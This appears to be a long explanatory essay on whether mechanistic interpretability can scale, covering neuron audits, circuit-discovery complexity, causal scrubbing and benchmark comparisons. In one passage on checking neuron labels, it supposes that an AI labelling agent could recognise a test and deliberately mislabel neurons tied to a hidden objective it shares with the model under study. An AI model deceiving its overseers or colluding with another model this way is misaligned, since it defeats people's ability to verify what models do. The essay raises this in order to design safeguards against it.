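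That model is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A "pole" seems to mean one side of a neuron's range. In GPT-2 XL, activations rarely go far below zero, but a neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative. The model can use the two sides for different purposes.

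Counting each neuron's two sides separately is reasonable, but it makes the neurons look cleaner than they are. A neuron that responded to legal language on its positive side and recipes on its negative side would have two clean sides, but most people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of sides are clean, and the two sides of a neuron are independent, both sides are clean in only 81% of neurons, and many of those could still respond to two unrelated things.

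The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is about 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody yet understands. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and has promised the details in a technical companion paper.

### Why other researchers are less impressed

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why this is hard to settle. Someone who knows its history can see one idea that grew, but there are still at least two possibilities for what the neuron is doing on a given prompt.

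According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything, particularly when neurons act in combination. helioxpodcast reports that by the mid-2020s he already thought the most ambitious version of the field's aim, turning a leading model into logic that people can read, was probably dead.

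*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher opinions. In one, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internal computation that researchers understand at below 0.01%. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights, and the label "responds to 'pr'" explains very little of what most of them do. A team could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to explain how the model plans a reply. Hilton's figure is presumably a rough way of making that point, since there is no agreed method for measuring such a percentage.

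Cammarata's own view of neurons supports Hilton. In a passage Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he now thinks less about what a neuron responds to and more about "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". By that standard, a list of what activates a neuron is at most half of an explanation.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems unfair to Cammarata's claim about the cat-and-car neuron, which other researchers can test by examining the same neuron. The word better fits his most ambitious claim, that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, perhaps in the near term. He labels that claim "highly speculative". He also calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar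 a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his explanations and his speculation.

thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were overjoyed by the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. None of this makes Cammarata wrong, but it is a reason to give the specialists' reaction more weight.

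Separate research by Arora, Wu and colleagues supports part of his case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. A team that can work with neurons directly doesn't have to train a sparse autoencoder or label millions of extra features. The result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a circuit can involve only a few neurons even if each of them also has other functions elsewhere.

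Other recent work still favours the older view. The three neurons in *DUNE* respond to several kinds of text that are hard to capture in one description, and the survey by Barez and colleagues gives superposition as a reason for polysemantic neurons. Even at Goodfire, Balsam doesn't expect neurons to be enough. He considers them fairly tractable already, but thinks researchers will need different tools for attention and for the activations that pass between layers.

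As of early November 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of the audit, and the essay has not been peer-reviewed. For now, it is good evidence that researchers gave up on some neurons too early, but much weaker evidence that they can explain whole models.

### What people would still do

Someone has to decide what the agents should investigate. Circuit Oracle answers questions, so its user must first think of one. Cammarata would rather have AI systems label everything in a model before anyone asks questions. He argues that "deception" is a useful starting point but probably too vague, and that the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour will have a finer structure that nobody can guess without looking. Olah wants to explain the whole model for a similar reason. A person would still have to decide which of the millions of labels were worrying.

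People also have to check the labels. If someone spent half an hour on each neuron in GPT-2 XL, checking would take the 85 person-years estimated earlier, however quickly the AI had written the labels. Checking a random sample of 500 would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. But a sample only estimates the error rate and leaves most of the errors unfound. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the model would have more than 15,000 wrong labels, and the sample would identify only about 25 of them. The sample would also probably miss anything rare. If 30 neurons were involved in a dangerous behaviour, the chance that the sample included even one of them would be about 5%.

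Other AI systems could check the rest, but two models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. A neuron can seem to have one meaning in Wikipedia text but respond to something quite different in computer code. If neither the agent that wrote the label nor the one that checked it looked at code, they could agree on a label that misses the neuron's other meaning.

The team would also have to decide how far to trust the agents, which are also models that nobody can fully explain. It could mix synthetic neurons like MAIA's with the real ones and count how often an agent labelled them correctly. This would catch a careless agent if the synthetic neurons were as hard to label as the real ones. It would be less reliable against an agent that could recognise the test and had a reason to mislabel particular neurons, such as those behind a hidden objective it shared with the model it was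 studying. To guard against that, people would have to choose some of the neurons themselves and repeat the experiments without the agent's help.

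## Does the work grow faster than the model?

AI agents may reduce the hours people spend on each part of a model, but this won't be enough if the number of things to explain grows much faster than the model does. Olah hoped the effort need not grow exponentially, because a network's parameters are a finite list. But the parts of a network act in combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

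### Pairs, triples and larger groups

GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs:

307,200 × 307,199 ÷ 2 ≈ 47 billion

Spending one second on each pair of neurons would take about 7,300 person-years. There are also nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. A model with twice as many neurons would have four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, and the number of larger groups would grow even faster. No team could examine all of these groups, even with AI assistants.

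The usual reply is that a team can ignore nearly all of these groups, because only a few connections matter for any one computation. For example, ACDC kept only 68 of about 32,000 connections for a task in which GPT-2 small had to predict a later year. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, describes circuits as sparse parts of a model that capture specific aspects of its behaviour, and finds them by pruning the other connections.

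But a connection that is useless for one computation may be essential for another. If every behaviour relied on 68 connections that no other behaviour used, about 470 behaviours would account for all 32,000. To explain a whole model, a team needs to know how many important connections each neuron has, and whether that number rises with the size of the model. The earlier estimate for GPT-2 XL assumed ten per neuron. If the number stays at ten in larger models, doubling the neurons doubles the connections to study, but if each neuron has important connections to a fixed share of the others, the connections to study quadruple.

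In brains, the number of connections per neuron rises with size. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single neuron in a mouse's cortex receives input from thousands of others, roughly as many connections as in the entire nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. The number of weights per neuron also rises in larger language models, from about 3,200 in GPT-2 XL to about 15,000 in Qwen3-32B, although many of these weights may be unimportant.

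Larger groups may add less work than their number suggests, at least in the worm. *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain* (2018) describes statistical models of up to 50 of its neurons. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, but the researchers fitted the models using only each neuron's average activity and the correlations between pairs. The models successfully predicted many patterns that involve more than two neurons. If language models were similar, a team that understood the pairs might not have to study most of the triples separately. However, when the researchers calculated what would happen if one neuron's activity stayed constant, they found effects throughout the network, so the pairs did not form small, independent circuits.

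### Which circuits are hard to find?

Even if only a few neurons matter for a computation, someone has to find them. Any subset of the neurons could be the circuit. A network with 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An efficient algorithm wouldn't try them all, but some problems may not have one. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. Nobody has found a method that fast for the problems they call NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

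*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves which questions about circuits are hard in this sense for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made entirely of layers of neurons.

| Task | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on one input | Hard |
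| Find one that reproduces the output on every possible input | Harder still |
| Find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, whose removal changes the output on one input | Hard |
| Find neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another | Tractable |
| Find a circuit of any size that reproduces the output on one input, and one neuron it cannot do without | Tractable |

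Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. If the field's usual assumptions hold, no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Using networks with fewer layers doesn't help either.

Testing neurons one at a time can fail to show which ones a network needs. Suppose a network gives the right answer when a certain total is between 4 and 6. Neuron A adds 5, neuron B adds 3, and neuron C subtracts 3, so the total is 5. Removing A lowers the total to 0, removing B lowers it to 2, and removing C raises it to 8. Each removal takes the total out of range, so a researcher who tests the neurons one at a time will keep all three. But A is enough on its own, because B and C cancel each other. The researcher would only discover this by removing B and C together, and in other networks the neurons that cancel might come in groups of ten or a hundred.

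ACDC removes one connection at a time, so it can make this mistake. Adolfi and colleagues think it still gives interesting results because it suits the last task in the table. A researcher can do that task by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit that remained just before the last removal still works, and it needs the neuron whose removal changed the output. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing, and people would waste time trying to explain them.

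These proofs show that no fast method works on every network, but the search may still be easier in the networks people train, because the difficult cases may be strange ones that training never produces. The satisfiability problem is an encouraging precedent. It involves deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This is hard in the worst case, but software solves many practical examples reasonably well. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can translate the hard single-input tasks in the table into satisfiability problems and use that software, though this doesn't work for the task that covers every input.

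Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. They point out that automated methods often give conflicting results, and that some of the circuits they find reproduce a model's behaviour on the test inputs but not elsewhere. Both problems could also arise because current methods are poor. The theory is a good reason not to promise the smallest circuit, or one that works on every input, but it doesn't show that a useful explanation can't be found.

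### What does understanding save?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much work an explanation can save. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no layers of neurons, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved how accurate the networks were. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

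The researchers found that the attention head reads mainly from the larger numbers and copies what it reads to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. When the input is 7, 12, 40 and 41, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 contributes most to the output.

Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is without requiring any of this knowledge. A shorter proof uses part of the explanation. Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation, including the finding that the head attends more to larger numbers regardless of the last number.

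| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | At least 70.2% |

Going from the first proof to the second cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the work only 16-fold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks are equally accurate throughout, but the researchers can prove less about them with the shorter proofs because they have to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible.

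This is good evidence that understanding a network can slow the growth of the work. If the networks had to choose among five numbers instead of four, the number of operations needed to check every input would grow about 80-fold, while the number needed for the proof that uses part of the explanation would grow only about 1.6-fold.

The main obstacle to doing this with larger models was noise. Suppose a network adds up 100 small contributions that were left out of an explanation, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they vary independently, they mostly cancel out, and the total is usually less than 0.1 in either direction. But a researcher who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. If the same thing happens at the next step, the allowance grows again. Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified the calculation that determines the head's attention. Simplifying the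 whole calculation at once caused only a small error, but when they simplified each stage separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

That was in a one-layer network, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. The proofs by Wu and colleagues did cover a layer of neurons, but their networks, which combine elements of a mathematical group, were also tiny. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. They also suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up. More labour would help only if the noise had a structure that everyone had overlooked.

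### Computation with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has a more general reason to doubt that every computation has a short explanation. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do much faster than by running them step by step.

His best-known example, Rule 30, turns one row of ones and zeros into the next. Each new digit depends on the digit above it and that digit's two neighbours. The new digit is 1 if the left neighbour is 1 and the other two are both 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by zeros, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle digits of these four rows are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and people have found no pattern in how they continue. No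 known method finds the millionth middle digit without working through essentially all the rows before it, but no one has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

Wolfram has suggested that trained neural networks contain computation of this kind too. Training keeps whatever happens to work, and a computation can work even if there is no summary of it that people could follow. If a large part of a language model were like this, even a huge team could do little more than restate its weights.

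However, a process can have no shortcut and still be easy to understand. You can learn Rule 30 in a minute, even though predicting its results takes a lot of work. A telephone directory may have no shorter description, but it is quick to use and every entry makes sense. Much of what a language model knows is probably more like the directory, since you can't work out from a general principle that the capital of France is Paris. The difficult case for the labour argument is a long computation that has no pattern and doesn't divide into parts that make sense separately.

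Trained networks also get new examples right, which they could hardly do without having found regularities. The modular-addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned from some of the possible sums, then solved the others using a short piece of trigonometry. This is a good reason to expect that much of a capable model has a shorter description, though the weights may not implement the regular part in a tidy way.

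GPT-2 XL also takes only 48 steps, one per layer, to produce a token, which leaves less room for irreducible computation than a million rows of Rule 30. But each new token becomes input for another pass through the layers, so a long answer may involve many thousands of steps.

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have some predictable features. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they can predict its pressure. A team might be able to describe a model's usual behaviour in a similar way. Such a description would be less useful for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour, which might depend on details it leaves out.

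There may be no way to show that Wolfram is right about a particular model. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of everything, so failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that none exists. Greenblatt's rules for "is" and "was" may be irreducible, and so may the activity that sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce, but researchers may also have been looking for the wrong kind of explanation.

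### Forty years with a map of a worm

Biologists have spent decades on a nervous system with far fewer parts than any language model. In the late 1960s, Sydney Brenner chose the worm *C. elegans* because it was small and regular enough to map completely. *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* describes how his group printed electron microscope images on paper, traced the nerve fibres through thousands of them with coloured pens, and listed the contacts between neurons. The map came out in 1986. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), another 26 years passed before more powerful computers and other advances made new studies of this kind possible.

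The map has been very useful but has not explained the worm. Haspel and colleagues say that nobody has yet simulated the whole nervous system, and that the wiring is a poor guide to how one neuron's activity affects another. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) say in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour "remains unresolved", although studies have had more success predicting how it moves.

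Much of the difficulty comes from missing data, so the worm is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that enough effort will explain anything. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and biologists have little direct evidence about whether particular synapses excite or inhibit. An interpretability team would be in a similar position if it had a diagram of a network without the weights. Recordings are also incomplete. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) uses a simplified model of the worm's neurons because each experiment recorded only some of them. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that data on molecules, wiring and activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms.

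Haspel and colleagues believe biologists can now fill these gaps. They propose to stimulate neurons one at a time and in combination, while recording all the others, to work out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. They would then use the results to build a simulation that behaves like the worm.

An interpretability team can already record, copy and alter an AI model completely, while worm researchers are still working towards that kind of access. Research on the worm shows that a list of parts and connections is not enough to explain a system, but we can learn little from it about how long it would take to explain an AI model.

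### The Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I, as neuroscientists would study a brain. Access was not a problem, because they could record all 3,510 transistors, and remove any of them, while the processor started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

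*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 were necessary for one or two games but not for all three. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor just because that game needs it.

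Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, they found real signals, including the processor's clock. Still, they concluded that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

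This case is more troubling for the labour argument than the worm. The researchers had complete access to a system with about one-ninetieth as many parts as GPT-2 XL has neurons, and they knew what a good explanation would look like. Hiring 100 more people to repeat the same experiments on more games would mostly have produced a longer list of transistors that seemed to belong to particular games.

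But the processor can be explained, since engineering students learn how such chips work. The fault was in the methods, and interpretability researchers have some better ones. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Researchers can get closer to that with a language model by writing two prompts that differ in one detail and patching activations between them. They can also read the weights, as the curve team did. However, engineers divided the processor into registers, adders and other modules that people could understand, and nobody did that for a neural network.

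### Are the parts of larger models easier to explain?

The work needed to explain a larger model also depends on whether each part takes more or less time to understand. Olah expected concepts to become clearer as models improved, at least until the models reached roughly human ability. Cammarata now says that larger models have narrower neurons, but his figures for GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are not directly comparable.

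By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 labelling project applied the same automatic test to models of several sizes, and the scores tended to fall as the models got larger. This could be because neurons in larger models are more complicated, or because they respond to subtler things that GPT-4 described badly. In 2025, Gao and colleagues found that larger weight-sparse models offered a better combination of ability and simple circuits, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

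This is not much evidence for such an important question. A better study would take several models of different sizes from one family, sample the same number of neurons from each, and ask people to explain the neurons without telling them which model each came from. It would record the hours they spent as well as the results.

Larger models have many more neurons to explain, even if each one gets easier. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million, more than five times as many as GPT-2 XL. To label them all in the 171 person-years estimated for GPT-2 XL, a team would have to cut the time per neuron from an hour to less than 12 minutes. If the time instead rose in proportion to the number of weights each neuron has, the job would take more than 4,000 person-years. The work would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which is far from exponential, but the team would still need about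 24 times as many people to finish in the same time.

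## How would a team know its explanation is right?

A bigger team would explain more of a model, but it would also produce more wrong explanations that look right. If each wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing the team's check, about five out of 100 will pass. The team may then publish those and forget the ones that failed. People also tend to notice examples that agree with an idea they already have, so a wrong explanation can become more convincing the longer they work on it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

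A team can guard against this by writing down its predictions before each experiment, testing them on inputs it did not use to form the explanation, and recording how many explanations it tried. The field has no agreed standard for such tests. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a history and survey of interpretability, argues that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare methods.

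### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Suppose a team thinks that one attention head supplies the name "Mary" in sentences like the one about John and the drink. Before removing the head, the team should write down how much worse it expects the model to do on such sentences, and name some tasks that the removal should not affect, such as recalling capital cities. It should also remove some randomly chosen heads for comparison, because if removing any head does as much damage, the result is only weak evidence for the explanation.

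The outcome also depends on what the team puts in the head's place. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the rest, and the later layers work properly only when the number is near 10. Replacing the output with zero could stop the model from working, even if the difference between 9 and 11 has no effect on the answer. Replacing it with the average, 10, does less damage, but the component never outputs 10. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends using the component's output on another input chosen at random. The later layers then always receive a 9 or an 11, and only the connection between that number and the current input is lost.

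*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned checks on circuits into formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. The tests cover how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they matched the model. A team that had worked out a role for every connection in those two circuits would have spent some of its time on connections that hardly mattered.

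### Causal scrubbing

An ablation usually tests one claim at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, by replacing everything that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Redwood Research illustrates it with a small network that receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. A simplified version of the test goes like this:

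1. Take an input, such as 5, 6, 7.
2. Pick another input at random whose first number is also greater than 3, such as 8, 0, 4. Replace A's activation with its activation on that input.
3. Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as 1, 9, 2.
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input at all.
5. Let D combine these, see whether the network still gives the right answer, and repeat the test with many other inputs.

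If A passes on only whether the first number is greater than 3, swapping a 5 for an 8 doesn't make the answers worse. If A also passes on the exact number and D uses it, the swap does. In a deeper network, the software makes such swaps at every layer, so a single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether brackets balance. The sequence "(())" balances, but "())(" does not, although it has equal numbers of each bracket and starts with an opening one. The researchers thought that two attention heads checked the counts and the first bracket, while a third checked that no bracket closed too early. They scored the explanation by how much of the network's performance survived:

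performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

If the normal loss were 1, the loss with shuffled answers 5 and the loss after scrubbing 2, the score would be 75%. In the real experiment, the explanation scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads worked, and 84% with details of the third instead. With both sets of details, it scored 72%. The score fell because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, and each swap can expose a mistake.

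The two-head account of how a model continues A B C A B scored lower under this method, recovering only 35% of the performance on web text chosen so that spotting repetition would probably help. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the model compare three tokens in a row and by allowing more information to flow from the first layer. This was real progress, but an explanation in which everything matters would permit no swaps and score 100%, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how much the explanation leaves out.

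One of the method's developers later admitted to being unsure how to interpret the scores. The developer would have taken a score of 95% to mean that an explanation was basically correct, but didn't know whether much lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". The same developer doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under a similar test, which is consistent with that doubt because those networks are tiny.

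An explanation can also pass when it is wrong. If every sentence in the data that mentions Paris also mentions France, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a Paris detector from a France detector. And if the explanation omits heads that push against the right answer, scrubbing those heads may improve the model's performance and hide other omissions. Redwood suggests asking an adversary to make the explanation more specific in whatever way hurts the score most. A large organisation could assign some of its extra people to this, which would probably be more useful than having them produce more explanations.

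### Labels that fit only the best examples

Causal scrubbing needs a precise account of a computation, but most of the explanations in a large labelling project are short descriptions of what activates a neuron or feature. Researchers often start from the inputs that activate the neuron or feature most strongly. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 words in a collection of text. The 20 that activate it most strongly are all days of the week, but only 300 of the other 980 are. A researcher who saw only those 20 might label the neuron "days of the week", which would describe just 32% of the words that activate it.

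Sampling weak activations as well as strong ones would expose this, and Cammarata sampled both when he sorted the curve images. The researcher should also collect days of the week and count how many activate the neuron, because the label may be too broad. Even then, the sample may come from the wrong kind of text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early Google language model, in which a neuron's apparent meaning varied with the dataset researchers used to find it.

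Automatic scores should catch bad labels, but a good score doesn't show that a label describes anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy cannot write a sentence, and it did not learn whatever its features represent.

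For each autoencoder, an AI model wrote labels for 100 features. It then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared. Those scores were close to chance, so the test can give low scores.

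Features from a random network may be easy to label because the network still receives a consistent input for a word such as "Tuesday", which leaves a recognisable trace in its activations. An autoencoder can find a feature for that trace, and "the word Tuesday" is an accurate label. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, because 2<sup>3</sup> is 8. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but it tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way.

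Earlier studies had been more favourable. *Towards Monosemanticity* found that automatic scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models. Other researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect what the models learned. They want researchers to routinely run the same analysis on a random network, which would mostly require computing and take little of people's time.

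### Several explanations of one network

Suppose a team avoids all these mistakes and finds an explanation that passes. Other explanations might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to do this:

- Check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1.
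- Check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

The network was so small that the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a series of simple logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps, testing each match by patching in activations from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 arrangements of neurons.

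The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit-based search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These figures exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. They count two circuits as different explanations even if the circuits differ by only one unnecessary neuron or run the same algorithm in different neurons. The tests were also easy, because two inputs that can each be 0 or 1 have only four combinations, apart from some added noise. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations for each task. A language model does many more tasks, so there may be fewer explanations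 for each, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

A team can sometimes decide between two explanations by running an experiment for which they predict different results. Suppose that under one explanation a certain neuron detects two 1s, and under the other it detects a 1 in the first position only. The team runs the network on the input 1, 0 and replaces the neuron's activation with the one from 0, 0. If the neuron detects two 1s, its activation is the same for both inputs, so the answer stays at 1. If it detects a 1 in the first position only, the replacement switches it off and the answer becomes 0. Checking the explanations' answers could not decide between them, because both give the right answers.

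Realistic models show signs of the same problem. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and in transformers even paraphrasing the prompts can do so. An organisation could test for this by giving two groups different prompts for the same behaviour and comparing the circuits they find.

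Méloux and colleagues also discuss the argument that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits, as long as it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. The argument is a good one when the explanations agree everywhere. But two explanations of a language model may agree on every prompt the team tried and disagree on one it didn't, and a safety team needs to know about that disagreement.

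### Comparison with simpler methods

A useful explanation should help people do something better than they could without it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders meet this standard on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from existing labels for the autoencoders' own features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

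In the detection task, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from those that didn't. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult, such as those that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, each method had to make the model work the concept into its replies. An AI judge gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score combined the three ratings and was zero if any of them was zero.

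| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and a new passage would score highly if its first number was large. With 144 labelled examples for each concept, difference in means easily beat the autoencoders, which take far more compute to train.

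The last row of the table suggests that the existing labels often pointed to the wrong feature for detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but this was still only about as good as counting words. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the result. Choosing a different feature did not improve steering, however, and they left open whether better labels would.

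Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench by replacing the automatic feature labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to features that were active on posts with that tag. Features labelled this way steered the larger Gemma model nearly as well as LoRA, a standard method of adjusting a model's weights, but not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions.

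This is good evidence that some features do what their labels suggest. But the researchers kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, from dictionaries of about 131,000 features, so the result provides little evidence about the rest. A team trying to explain a whole model would also have to explain the features with less clear labels.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in March 2025, shortly before it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, which did particularly poorly on the unfamiliar prompts. This was a fair test for safety work, since attackers are unlikely to stick to familiar wording.

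The best defence of the autoencoders is that they can reveal a concept nobody thought of, as happened with the missing curve detectors, whereas the simpler methods need someone to name a concept and provide examples of it. Researchers can then study the new concept with a simpler method. AxBench and DeepMind's experiment don't measure this advantage, but they do show that having a dictionary with a feature for "harmful intent" doesn't guarantee that a team will know when a model has recognised it.

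### The unexplained remainder

Even a correctly labelled set of features leaves out some of what the model does. Olah has called the missing part "dark matter". Interpretability researchers know it matters because a model performs worse without it, much as astronomers infer from its gravity that dark matter exists.

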